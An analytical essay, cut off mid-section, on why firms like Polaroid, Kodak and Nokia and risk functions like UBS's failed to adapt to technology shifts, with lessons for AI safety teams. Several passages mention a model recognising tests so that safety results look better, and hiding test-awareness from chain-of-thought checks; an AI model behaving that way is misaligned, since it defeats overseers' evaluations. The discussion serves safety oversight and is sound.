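Polaroid sold instant cameras at or below cost and made its profit on the film. In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) studied how the company responded to digital imaging. Polaroid formed an electronic imaging group in 1981 and opened a microelectronics laboratory in 1986 that cost about $30 million. By 1989 it was spending 42% of its R&D budget on digital imaging, according to Tripsas and Gavetti's figures, as quoted by Wu, Wan and Levinthal (2014) in *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms*. By 1993 the electronic imaging group had a working megapixel camera for consumers. In Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Gavetti later called it arguably the first of its kind.

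Polaroid's senior managers believed that ambitious research creates its own market. They had spent eight and a half years and $500 million on the SX-70, an instant camera launched in 1972. They also believed that photography companies make their money on film. Davies's MIT lecture *Polaroid* quotes the remark "All the money is in the software," where "software" means film. The managers funded digital imaging generously because they believed in research, but they put little of it on sale because they believed the money was in film.

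Polaroid's digital group thought cameras were worth selling even if they used no film. Tripsas said in a 2021 Convergence interview, *New TM Professor Brings Expertise on How Firms Adapt To Technology*, that managers would not release a digital camera until it could produce an instant print. Customers turned out to be happy to look at pictures on a screen. The group lost the argument and had to work on a digital X-ray machine, which flopped. Polaroid did not bring out a digital camera, the PDC-2000, until 1996, and it went bankrupt in 2001.

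Wu and colleagues offer a less damning explanation. In their mathematical model, a firm that already owns factories, a brand and a sales network can rationally choose the less promising technology if that technology uses what the firm owns. Suppose a digital camera that prints has a 30% chance of success and, if it succeeds, would be worth 100 to Polaroid, which has film factories. A camera without a printer has a 60% chance but would be worth 40. The expected values are 30 and 24, so Polaroid should choose the printing camera. A newcomer without film factories might value success with either camera at 40, and should choose the one without a printer.

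Polaroid could have gone bankrupt even if its bet was reasonable, so the dispute inside the company is better evidence of which explanation is right. The digital group presumably knew much of what senior managers knew about the technology but came to the opposite conclusion. This suggests that their beliefs differed, although the group may also have cared less about the film business.

### Kodak

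The Kodak engineer Steve Sasson built the first portable digital camera in 1975. Kodak patented the camera but did not sell it. Managers worried about film, but they also doubted that customers would pay a high price for blurry pictures on a television screen. The popular story that Kodak buried the camera to protect film leaves out this second concern.

*Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022) traces 24 major decisions Kodak made between 1972 and 2007 and finds little inertia. It draws on interviews with 27 decision-makers who had spent an average of 24 years at the company, checked against annual reports, speeches, internal documents and press coverage. In 1978, Kodak forecast that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s, which is roughly when it did. From the early 1980s, the company put a third of its research budget into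 digital technology. It set up separate digital business units, bought a drug company for $5.1 billion, hired two chief executives from outside and, in the mid-1990s, tried to find a buyer for the whole firm. Kodak had the largest share of the US digital camera market in 2004 and 2005 but went bankrupt in 2012.

Vinokurova and Kapoor blame Kodak's failure on a combination of circumstances. Film was so profitable that every new business looked disappointing by comparison. Nobody knew when people would want digital cameras, or how a company would make money from them. Film also kept growing through most of the 1990s, so digital photography looked like a failure until shortly before it took over. Kodak's first professional digital cameras, introduced in 1991, cost at least $20,000 each, and Kodak sold 974 of them in about three years. In 1997, the year chief executive George Fisher had expected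 the digital business to break even, Kodak lost $440 million on it.

This is strong evidence that Kodak saw digital photography coming and was willing to spend on it, but weaker evidence against inertia in general. Vinokurova and Kapoor's own review of earlier research lists judging a new technology by existing financial measures as one cause of inertia, and comparing digital cameras with film's profits seems very close to that. The interviewees also had a personal interest in saying they had tried hard, though the archives support much of their account.

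Kodak looks more like a case of the failure trap than the competency trap. It split into 17 business units in 1984 and went back to three divisions in 1989. Over the decades it tried copiers, drugs, products that combined film with digital files, digital cameras and finally inkjet printers. Employees were unsure where the company was going. In *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (2025), the published version of the study, Vinokurova and Kapoor question whether such efforts at renewal can work when a company expects very good results in a very uncertain market.

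### Nokia

In 2007 Nokia had 49% of the world smartphone market and Apple had 3%. By 2010 Nokia's share had fallen to 34% and Apple's had risen to 16%. Nokia replaced its chief executive, gave up developing its own phone software and eventually left the phone business.

For *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) conducted 76 interviews with Nokia's managers and engineers and with outside experts. They found that Nokia knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch and had fairly good specifications for it. The chief executive raised touch screens at every executive meeting. Vuori and Huy attribute much of what went wrong afterwards to fear.

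Top managers feared competitors and shareholders. They pressed middle managers to work faster without telling them how serious the threat was. Middle managers were afraid of their bosses and rival departments, and worried little about the iPhone. Some described executives shouting at people who brought bad news. Middle managers promised too much, hid poor usability test results and faked progress in demonstrations. None of the top managers was a software engineer, so they had little chance of noticing the deception. One executive thought a touch-screen phone was almost ready when it was badly delayed. Because top managers believed the software was in better shape than it was, they moved people from working on the operating system to working on individual phones, which made the software worse.

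Vuori and Huy conducted their interviews in 2012 and later, when everyone knew the outcome. To limit the effects of hindsight, they separately asked people at different levels about the same events, and they saw confidential documents from the time. They showed their explanation to 23 of the interviewees, and 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 managers and asked for objections. Of the 37 replies, 34 supported the explanation, but with a response rate of 11%, it is hard to tell what the other managers thought.

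Fear was probably only one cause of Nokia's failure. Phone makers had begun to compete on software instead of radio technology, and Nokia was weaker at software. Samsung avoided the problem by adopting Google's Android system. Better reporting would have revealed Nokia's weakness earlier, but the company might still not have had enough time to fix it.

Nokia survived as a company. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) follows its move from phones to network equipment. A board appointed in 2012 got top managers to voice opinions they had been suppressing, according to Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear*.

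### Typesetters and Fujifilm

Makers of typesetting machines, which prepare text for printing, went through three major changes of technology, moving to photographic typesetting, then to cathode-ray tubes, and later to lasers (*Customer preference discontinuities*, 2008). *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) uses data on the industry from 1886 to 1990 to examine why established firms sometimes survive such changes.

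Wu and colleagues, citing Tripsas's study of the typesetting industry, report that established firms invested at least as much as newcomers in each new generation of machines but still made technically worse products. However, they owned large libraries of fonts that newcomers found difficult to replicate. The fonts kept their value when the machines changed, which gave the firms time to learn the new technology.

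This protection weakened in the late 1980s, when Adobe's PostScript became the industry standard. By 1988, anyone with the right desktop tools could make type that worked on many systems (Typotheque, *New Faces*). Adobe had licensed fonts from Mergenthaler Linotype, some dating from the 1800s, so an old font library could still earn money, but it no longer gave customers much reason to buy a particular company's machine.

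Fujifilm sold the same product as Kodak and survived the same change. Vinokurova and Kapoor found that the two companies spent similar shares of their sales on R&D. Both also looked for other uses for their knowledge of chemistry, Kodak in drugs and Fujifilm in drugs and cosmetics. Kodak gave up its drug and chemical businesses in the 1990s to concentrate on photography. Diversifying may have saved Fujifilm, but one pair of companies isn't enough evidence to establish that. Fujifilm was also smaller, with at most 81,000 employees to Kodak's 145,000, so it may have had less to replace.

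### How often do established firms fail?

Most research on the failure of established firms has relied on case studies. Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, tried to build a fairer sample. They began with 93 significant innovations since 1850 in consumer durables and office products, and found reliable information on 64. They included only product categories that sold more than a million units in 1994. Three experts rated each innovation from 1 to 9 on how different its technology was and how much more it offered customers. Of the 64, 53 averaged at least 5 on both.

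Chandy and Tellis defined an incumbent as a firm that already sold the previous generation of the product. Incumbents were the first to sell 47% of the 53 radical innovations and newcomers 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Incumbents' share was 27% before the Second World War and 74% after it. *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, makes the stronger claim that most radical innovations come from established firms.

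These figures are good evidence against the idea that incumbents rarely innovate, but they don't give a survival rate. If 20 companies make typewriters and one of them launches the first word processor, Chandy and Tellis would count that as an innovation by an incumbent, even if the other 19 closed. A firm can also innovate and still fail, as Kodak did. The sample also leaves out radical products that never found a large market, and the firms that bet on them.

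Explanations of failure have a weak record too. The best known is Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, in which established firms improve their products beyond what customers need, and rivals with simpler or cheaper products then take their market. King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, asked experts about 77 of the theory's own examples. Only seven clearly fitted all four parts of the theory: the established firms had been improving their products steadily, had overshot their customers' needs, could have responded but did not, and floundered as a result. Many of the other firms did struggle, but for reasons the theory doesn't cover.

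Studying famous failures makes it easy to mistake a common habit for a cause. Suppose 100 firms face a new technology, and 80 of them judge it by the profits of the old one. Half of those 80 fail, and so do half of the other 20, so the habit makes no difference. But a researcher who studied only the failures would find the habit in 40 of the 50 and might well blame it. The researcher would have to look at the survivors to discover the mistake, and survivors tend to attract less attention.

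Whether a firm counts as a success also depends on when someone writes about it. In *Organisational Responses to Discontinuous Innovation*, Macher and Richman (2004) presented three "success stories" of established firms that had adapted to new technology, including Kodak. They acknowledged that they had not chosen the firms at random and that the firms had differed in how well they sustained their gains. Kodak was doing well in digital cameras at the time, but it was bankrupt eight years later.

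### Four causes of failure

The cases suggest four causes of failure, which call for different remedies. A firm may lack a skill, hold a wrong belief, fail to get information to the people who need it, or be in a market where it has no good options.

| Company | Most likely main cause | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Polaroid | Wrong belief about where profit would come from | A reasonable bet on assets it already owned |
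| Kodak | No move that could replace film's profits | Wrong belief that new businesses should match film |
| Nokia | Blocked information | Missing skill in software |

Kodak is the hardest to classify. Fujifilm's survival shows that a photographic film company could survive the change, so the claim that Kodak had no good move is too strong unless it means that no move would have kept Kodak as large and profitable as before. If a smaller company would have been a good outcome, the managers' high expectations were part of the problem.

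Lack of skill was not the main cause in any of these three cases, though it was a large part of the trouble in photolithography. The typesetter makers lacked skill in each new generation of technology and survived anyway. The usual advice to invest early in new skills therefore looks incomplete, especially since Polaroid and Kodak followed it and still failed.

### Is a safety team like a firm?

By 2010 nobody at Nokia could ignore the fall in market share. A safety team has no revenue or customers to lose, so it has no comparable figure to show that its tests have stopped working. Its results may even improve, as Anthropic's did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned to recognise tests. Sales can also mislead. Kodak's film business kept growing while film's replacement was on the way. Similarly, a safety team's chat tests could still find real faults every month after the worst risks have moved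 to agents.

Serious accidents are too rare for a lab to learn much about its risk from them. If the true chance of a catastrophe were 45% a year, a lab would still have about a 5% chance of going five years without one (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, five years without a catastrophe therefore can't rule out a risk as high as 45% a year. Near misses are more informative because they happen more often, provided that they have the same causes as catastrophes.

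A safety team also depends on its parent company, and it can't enter a new market or look for a buyer as a firm can. It is therefore more like Polaroid's digital imaging group than Polaroid itself. The group noticed the change, had the skill to respond and built a working camera, but it couldn't change the company's decision. Better training would not have helped it much. A safety team may have even less influence, because it often asks for a delay, while the digital group was offering its company something to sell.

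A company with no good move in a dying market can return its remaining money to shareholders and close, and Wu and colleagues accept that this would sometimes be the better choice. But if a safety team closes because none of its methods work on a new kind of model, the danger remains. The team's best move may then be to advise against building or releasing the model, though this too depends on the team's influence.

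Because of these differences, most lessons about prices, sales and diversification don't apply to safety teams. The base rates don't apply either, since nobody has a sample of safety teams to compare with Chandy and Tellis's 53 innovations. The more useful lessons are about how people inside an organisation treat evidence.

Early awareness and a large budget are weak evidence that an organisation is ready for a change in technology. In 1989 Polaroid spent 42% of its R&D budget on digital imaging, and could have cited that as proof that it took the technology seriously. A lab that cites the number of people it has working on agent safety is offering similar evidence. An example of a release that changed because of what those people found would be more convincing.

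Kodak's experience suggests judging new work by separate standards, because it usually looks poor beside mature work at first. A safety team could decide in advance what a new test for agents has to achieve in its first year, such as catching some failures before users report them. It would also need to decide what result would make it drop the test, or it could keep unsuccessful work going indefinitely.

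The lesson from Nokia applies to AI labs almost unchanged, because it concerns bosses and subordinates. Engineers who know that a monitor misses half of its targets may not want to say so just before a launch. A lab could ask the engineers and the executives separately how long the monitor needs before it is ready. If the engineers answer five months and the executives answer three weeks, bad news is not reaching the executives. The engineers would have to trust whoever collected the answers, so an outsider might do this better than their manager.

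The typesetter makers' experience applies only partly to safety teams. A safety team's access to models and its role in release decisions can give it time to adapt, as the font libraries did for those firms. But a printer who bought a second-rate machine still got good fonts, whereas the public gets very little from a safety team's access while the team's tests are out of date.

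## Risk and safety departments in other industries

Like AI safety teams, some departments in other industries look for the dangers in what their colleagues build or buy. Safety engineers, carmakers and bank risk controllers each had a method that worked well until a new technology or product undermined an assumption behind it.

### The Therac-25, and accidents in which nothing fails

Safety engineers developed most of their tools for mechanical and electrical machines. A fault tree, for example, traces an accident back to the combinations of failed parts that could cause it. If a switch and its backup each fail once in 1,000 uses, and they fail independently, both will fail about once in a million uses. Engineers who use this method assume that accidents happen because parts break, so they usually try to prevent accidents with better parts and backups.

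Software doesn't wear out. A programming mistake gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions occur, so a backup computer running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The earlier Therac-20 had separate hardware to block an unsafe beam, but AECL relied on software for much of that job in the Therac-25. AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 fault tree and did not explain the 10⁻¹¹ probability it assigned to the computer selecting the wrong energy.

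On two occasions at a clinic in Texas, an operator of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The screen showed the correction, but part of the program missed changes made within about eight seconds. The machine fired at X-ray strength without the metal target that should have been in the way. The Therac-20's software contained the same bug, but its hardware blew a fuse and nobody was hurt.

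AECL first looked for a broken part. After the second overdose, in July 1985, it suspected a small switch, changed the design and announced that safety had improved at least 100,000-fold. Four more overdoses followed. Kasper Instruments had made a similar error when it blamed its customers' wafers. The Texas clinic's physicist and the operator eventually worked out how to reproduce the fault. In 1987, under pressure from US and Canadian regulators, AECL added hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software, which restored some of the protection AECL had removed.

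Leveson and Turner point out that in most computer-related accidents, the program does what its designers asked for, but the designers left something out of the requirements. The Therac-25 is an imperfect example because its software contained coding errors. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, gave a clearer one in a 2011 talk. The Airbus A320's software sensibly stops pilots from using the thrust reversers in flight. When an A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, it skimmed over water on the runway, and the software followed its specification and treated the plane as still airborne. The pilots could not use the reversers in time, the plane ran off the runway and two people died.

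Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that new technology is changing how accidents happen, so engineers need a different way to explain them. Her model, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands based on the information it has about the system. Analysts list the commands and ask when it would be dangerous to give each one, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or stop it too soon. In the Warsaw landing accident, blocking the thrust reversers was dangerous once the plane was on the ground, so an analyst would ask how the software could get wrong information about whether it had landed. This method can reveal accidents that, as Leveson told the trade magazine *Control*, happen "even though nothing failed".

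Engineers have been slow to change their methods. Leveson (2026) writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most safety tools are still 50 to 70 years old. Her retrospective, *The Therac-25*, adds that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Leveson is promoting her own method, so she is not a neutral judge of the old ones. But the age of the tools suggests that even a famous accident led engineers to replace few of them.

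### Cars that work as designed

ISO 26262, a standard first published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2011, is the established method for managing safety risks in car electronics. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a fault that applies the brakes on a motorway. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the driving situation arises and how easily the driver could keep control. More dangerous hazards require stricter design and testing.

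The method works best when a car is safe as long as it does what its designers specified. That is a reasonable assumption for an airbag, but a driver-assistance system has to interpret what its cameras and radar detect. In 2016, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot system hit a lorry crossing a road in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The US road-safety regulator investigated and found no defect in the system.

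A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022) calls them "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the specification or the system's performance is not good enough. The standard also covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. ISO 26262 applies if a broken cable disables a lane-keeping camera, while ISO 21448 applies if the camera works but low sun hides the lane markings.

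The new standard supplements the older ISO 26262. It excludes faults that ISO 26262 already covers, so a carmaker has to use both on the same driver-assistance system. ISO says the new standard is not intended for existing functions with well-trusted checks, such as airbags and stability control.

The industry took years to adapt. ISO published a forerunner, *Road vehicles* (2019), eight years after the first edition of ISO 26262. The full standard followed in June 2022 and has been due for revision since October 2025. The cause of the change is less clear than in the Therac-25 case. Fatal crashes had made the problem public by 2019, but no single accident or law seems to have been decisive. Of the three cases, this is probably the closest to an industry adapting on its own initiative.

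### UBS and the mortgage market

Before 2008, banks relied on value at risk (VaR) to measure how much they could lose by trading. If a bank's one-day VaR is $100 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than that on only 1% of trading days, or two or three days a year. Banks usually estimated VaR from recent prices, so they assumed the near future would resemble the recent past.

The Swiss bank UBS expanded its business in securities backed by American mortgages, many of them subprime loans to borrowers with poor credit. It pooled such securities into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are divided into layers. The lowest layer takes the first losses, so the top layer, called "super senior", loses money only if losses are large. UBS kept many of the super senior layers because they paid too little to attract outside buyers, and it held about $50 billion of them just before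 the financial crisis.

UBS's April 2008 report to shareholders put its 2007 subprime losses at $18.7 billion. A desk of at most 40 people accounted for about two-thirds of that, according to CFO. UBS wrote off another $19 billion in the first quarter of 2008, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) later put the bank's write-downs up to mid-2008 at $42.8 billion, including $21.7 billion from super senior CDOs.

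UBS's VaR gave no warning of this. The data came from five fairly good years for the market, and the CDOs were too new to have a bad year on record. *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) reports that UBS filled the gap by treating the CDOs' top-rated layers, called super senior, like ordinary AAA-rated corporate bonds. But a super senior layer can look completely stable until losses wipe out the layers below it, and then lose value very quickly.

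UBS also entered many of the positions in VaR as zero. It had bought protection against the first few per cent of losses and regarded the positions as fully hedged, as Kirkpatrick (2009) explains in *The Corporate Governance Lessons from the Financial Crisis*. Suppose it held $1 billion of super senior CDOs with protection for the first 4%. If the CDOs lost 30% of their value, UBS would lose $300 million and recover $40 million, a net loss of $260 million on a position with a recorded risk of zero. At the margin of 0.2% that Kirkpatrick gives, the same position would have earned about $2 million a year.

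Banks check their value-at-risk (VaR) models by counting exceptions, the days on which they lose more than the model predicted. UBS had 29 in 2007, all in the second half of the year. Those in the third quarter were its first since 1998, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. A well-calibrated model should have produced about 21 exceptions in the eight and a half years before that, so having none was evidence that something was wrong with the model, though it probably looked like good news. Anthropic's 0% result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also too good to take at face value.

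### Did UBS's risk staff lack knowledge or power?

Risk controllers at UBS seem mainly to have lacked knowledge of the danger. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that they had recognised it and ignored it. The traders also seem to have believed that the positions were safe, since they added to them in the second quarter of 2007. The evidence is limited because the Commission relied partly on UBS's own inquiry and admitted that supervisors had missed the danger too.

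Some people at UBS saw part of the problem. Internal auditors told a risk committee that AAA-rated CDO layers could lose their protection suddenly. The committee asked for a detailed analysis, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. UBS's research analysts published pessimistic research on subprime mortgages, though even they did not expect AAA-rated securities to be affected. Risk controllers faced daily pressure from traders for quick approvals and tended to do their checks as quickly and minimally as possible. More authority might have given them time for better checks, but they would still have needed a reason to distrust the ratings.

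Jorion also reports a less charitable explanation from Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, who argued that large banks had the tools to run serious stress tests, which estimate losses in an imagined crisis, but lacked the incentive because they expected governments to rescue them. In support, Jorion cites research showing that the actual fall in American house prices was within the range that standard models would have forecast. Haldane's argument may explain why banks in general didn't look harder at their risks, but it fits UBS's traders less well if they sincerely thought they were safe.

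In December 2006, Goldman Sachs noticed that its mortgage desk's losses had exceeded its VaR for several days in a row. The bank investigated and cut its exposure, which spared it much of the damage in 2007. The same kind of measure failed at UBS. UBS couldn't simply have copied Goldman, because it valued its super senior holdings at face value and left them out of VaR, so they could not produce the same warning.

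UBS set firm limits for each business line only in the second half of 2007, about 18 months after its executive board approved the expansion. Regulators then pushed banks towards tougher stress tests. In 2009 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking rules, recommended reverse stress tests, in which a bank assumes it has failed and works out what could have caused it. Banks kept using value at risk (VaR) alongside these tests.

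A second method helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weak assumption. Stress testing was already the main risk tool of UBS's top managers, but they based the scenarios on past data, and the bank had discarded harsher ones as unrealistic. The stress tests therefore gave reassuring results for much the same reason as the bank's other method. An AI safety team could have this problem if it checked its behavioural tests by reading the model's chain of thought and the model could recognise a test without writing that down.

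### Change from inside, or after accidents?

| Case | How long adaptation took | What forced it | What happened to the old method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | About two years from the first known overdose to independent hardware protection | Injuries and deaths, then regulators | Engineers still use it, often without a newer one |
| Cars | Eight years from ISO 26262 to the forerunner of ISO 21448, eleven to the full standard | Probably the industry's own concern, as well as fatal crashes | Carmakers use it alongside the new one |
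| UBS | About 18 months from the growth plan to firm limits | Losses, then regulators | Banks use it alongside tougher stress tests |

AECL and UBS changed only after serious harm, but famous failures may not be typical of risk and safety departments, just as they are not typical of firms. Goldman's case is known mainly because its rivals did so badly.

It made sense to keep the old methods, because parts still break and VaR is still useful on ordinary days. But people may take a good result from an old method as evidence about dangers it doesn't cover. The car standards reduce this risk by stating which dangers each method covers.

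### Where AI differs

AI labs have much less time to adapt. ISO took almost three and a half years to turn its 2019 specification into a full standard, and an AI standard written at that pace could be out of date before it was finished. Three and a half years before December 2026, the leading AI systems were chat assistants, and neither reasoning models nor today's agents were available to the public.

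Labs also have few settled standards to extend. Car engineers could see what ISO 26262 left out because it was explicitly about malfunctions. AI companies mostly write their own safety policies. METR found common elements in them, but there is no agreement on which dangers a given test covers. A safety team could partly make up for this by publishing each test with a list of what it can't detect.

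Settled standards can also be a disadvantage. Banking's detailed international rules let UBS hold little capital against its super senior CDOs. In *The Current Financial Crisis* (2008), Blundell-Wignall, Atkinson and Lee argue that the rules even encouraged the mortgage boom. New rules published in 2004 cut the risk weight of a mortgage from 50% to 35%, or to 15–20% for banks that used their own models. If a bank must hold capital worth 8% of the weighted amount, a $100 mortgage needs $4 of capital at a 50% weight but only $1.20 at 15%. Other economists disputed how much this contributed to the boom. Still, a safety team whose tests are not official standards can replace a bad test without waiting for a committee or a regulator.

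An AI system's purpose is also harder to specify. Engineers can judge a lane-keeping system against a narrow purpose, but a general-purpose model is supposed to help with almost anything a user asks, so no specification could list every case in which its help would be dangerous. Leveson's approach may be more practical for an agent with a limited set of tools, because the team can go through the tools one by one. For a tool that deletes files, the team would ask when deletion is dangerous, for example when another team is still using the file, and whether the agent can find that out.

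## Dynamic capabilities: noticing a shift and reorganising for it

A safety team that has just replaced an outdated test may have to replace the new one a year later. Researchers who study firms call the ability to keep doing this a dynamic capability. *Dynamic capabilities and strategic management* (Teece, Pisano and Shuen, 1997) defines it as a firm's ability to combine, build and rearrange skills, including its partners' skills, when its surroundings change quickly. In 2007 Teece divided it into sensing, seizing and reconfiguring. Sensing means noticing a threat or an opportunity. Seizing means committing people and money to a response. Reconfiguring means rearranging what the organisation already has, which can include giving some of it up.

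### Capability or improvisation?

*Understanding Dynamic Capabilities* (Winter, 2003) distinguishes ordinary capabilities, which let a firm "make a living" in the short term, from dynamic capabilities, which extend, change or create ordinary ones. A safety team that runs a good jailbreak test on every new model is using an ordinary capability. A standing procedure for checking whether the test still works, and for building a replacement when it doesn't, is a dynamic capability.

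A firm can also change through what Winter calls "ad hoc problem solving", and it is hard for outsiders to tell from a single success whether a firm did this or used a dynamic capability. For example, when OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI may have followed a practised procedure, or a few able people may have improvised. A second incident would be more informative, because a team with a procedure should respond faster even if some staff have changed.

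Standing procedures cost money even in quiet years, so Winter weighs the costs and benefits of keeping one against those of improvising. Suppose a procedure takes up three people's time all year, and each technical shift then needs another two person-years of work. Without the procedure, each shift needs five. The two approaches take the same amount of work if a shift comes every year. If one comes every three years, the procedure takes 11 person-years per shift and improvising takes 5, so the procedure has to be justified by speed. If it cuts the time without a valid test from eight months to two, the lab spends six extra person-years to avoid six months of releasing models it can't properly test.

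Eisenhardt and Martin argued in 2000 that dynamic capabilities are specific, identifiable processes, such as product development or forming alliances, and that these look fairly similar from one firm to the next. Teece and colleagues had stressed distinctive processes that depend on a firm's own history and assets. If the processes are common, a firm can't expect a lasting advantage from them, because its rivals can have them too. This similarity helps a safety team, which can copy whatever works elsewhere and doesn't need an advantage over other safety teams.

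Eisenhardt and Martin also thought these processes would be simple and fragile in markets that change very fast, with unpredictable results. For a lab, this might favour a short rule, such as "no agent runs on company systems until a monitor covers it", over a long manual.

### What the studies of firms found

Firms with stronger dynamic capabilities tend to perform better. *Dynamic Capabilities and Organizational Performance* (Fainshmidt, Pezeshkan and colleagues, 2016) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.296 between the two after statistical correction. If both follow a bell curve, the firm with stronger dynamic capabilities would perform better in about 60% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% if there were no link.

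Fainshmidt and colleagues did not find a stronger link between dynamic capabilities and performance in industries where technology changes faster, although the theory predicts one. They found that higher-order dynamic capabilities were more strongly linked to performance than lower-order ones, and worked partly through the lower-order ones. In a safety team, a lower-order capability might be a procedure for building new tests, and a higher-order one might be the ability to redesign that procedure when it is too slow.

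Karna, Richter and Riesenkampff (2016), in *Revisiting the Role of the Environment in the Capabilities–Financial Performance Relationship*, drew on 115 studies and reached a different result. Ordinary and dynamic capabilities had positive effects of similar size on financial performance, and both effects were stronger in changing environments.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Fainshmidt and colleagues compared industries by technological change, while Karna and colleagues compared stable environments with changing ones, and an environment can change because of new customers or laws. Karna and colleagues also looked only at financial performance. Differences in measurement could explain the rest of the conflict. In *Dynamic capabilities and performance*, Baía and Ferreira (2019) reviewed 92 quantitative papers and found overlapping and sometimes conflicting definitions, and many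 different measures of performance.

The null result on technology is the more relevant one for a safety team, whose problem is technological change. But neither analysis measured anything like the validity of a safety test. The correlations also don't show whether capabilities or profits came first, because a profitable firm can more easily afford to experiment. The most useful finding is probably that ordinary capabilities matter about as much as dynamic ones. Karna and colleagues found that the two are closely associated, so a lab has little reason to think that being adaptable later will make up for careless testing now.

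A more basic objection is that the concept may be circular. If a lab handles the shift to agents well, an observer can conclude that it had strong dynamic capabilities, then use them to explain why it did well. Defining a capability as an ability to adapt makes this circular reasoning easy.

Kodak is an awkward case for the theory because it foresaw digital photography, invested in it and reorganised repeatedly. In 1995, an observer with a checklist for sensing, seizing and reconfiguring would have rated it highly. Concluding from its later bankruptcy that Kodak must have lacked dynamic capabilities would make the theory impossible to refute, but if Kodak did have them, they weren't enough to prevent the bankruptcy.

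The solution is to describe the practices before the outcome is known, and to measure something they affect more directly than final success. Baía and Ferreira think the most promising approach is to treat dynamic capabilities as causing change and intermediate results, which may then affect performance. For a safety team, the intermediate result could be the number of months between the first internal sign of a shift and the first valid test for it.

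### Sensing: training plans and trend lines

The best early warning of a technical shift usually comes from inside the company, as it did with reasoning models. An outsider can ask a lab whether its safety team sees training plans before a run starts and can test intermediate versions of a model during training. A team that first gets access to a model a few weeks before release is poor at sensing shifts, however well it tests the model then.

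Trend data can help, but only if the team tracks the right trend. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports this loss for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. It proposes the measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, the model typically gives the correct next piece of text about 17% more probability after a fall of 0.156, and about 2% more after a fall of 0.022. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and the Swedish news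 site Techkoll reports that METR puts it between roughly four and ten (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

A safety team relying on this alarm would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss was almost the same for GPT-4 and for GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Most of the company's progress in between came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, makes a sharper comparison between GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had about the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Loss didn't capture this difference because it describes a model before RL, and RL is what made o3 a reasoning model.

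Capability indices did show the change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on one such index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had over the previous two years. Epoch's fuller analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, but it came out 19 months after o1. Confirming a change in a trend takes several later data points, and by then the new systems are in use.

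In 2026 the pattern reversed. Loss began to fall much faster, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own showed a matching break in trend. METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use a longer output, so an index that lets models write at length can rise while loss stays flat, or stay on its old trend while loss drops.

The curve may have a more mundane explanation. OpenAI may have been catching up. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of improvements at once. Mowshowitz mentions a suspicion that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though he doubts it, and notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. Someone with access to OpenAI's training plans could check directly whether the company was catching up, but outsiders can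 only infer it from the curve.

A safety team therefore needs more than one measure, and a rule that an unexpected change in any of them leads to new tests. Relying on loss alone would also be risky if labs adopted it as a limit. Pachocki proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers should not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but listed drawbacks to using it as a limit. According to Lorica, one problem Anthropic raised is that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment difficulties.

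A developer could also game the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would understate its capability.

### Seizing: who can start a test?

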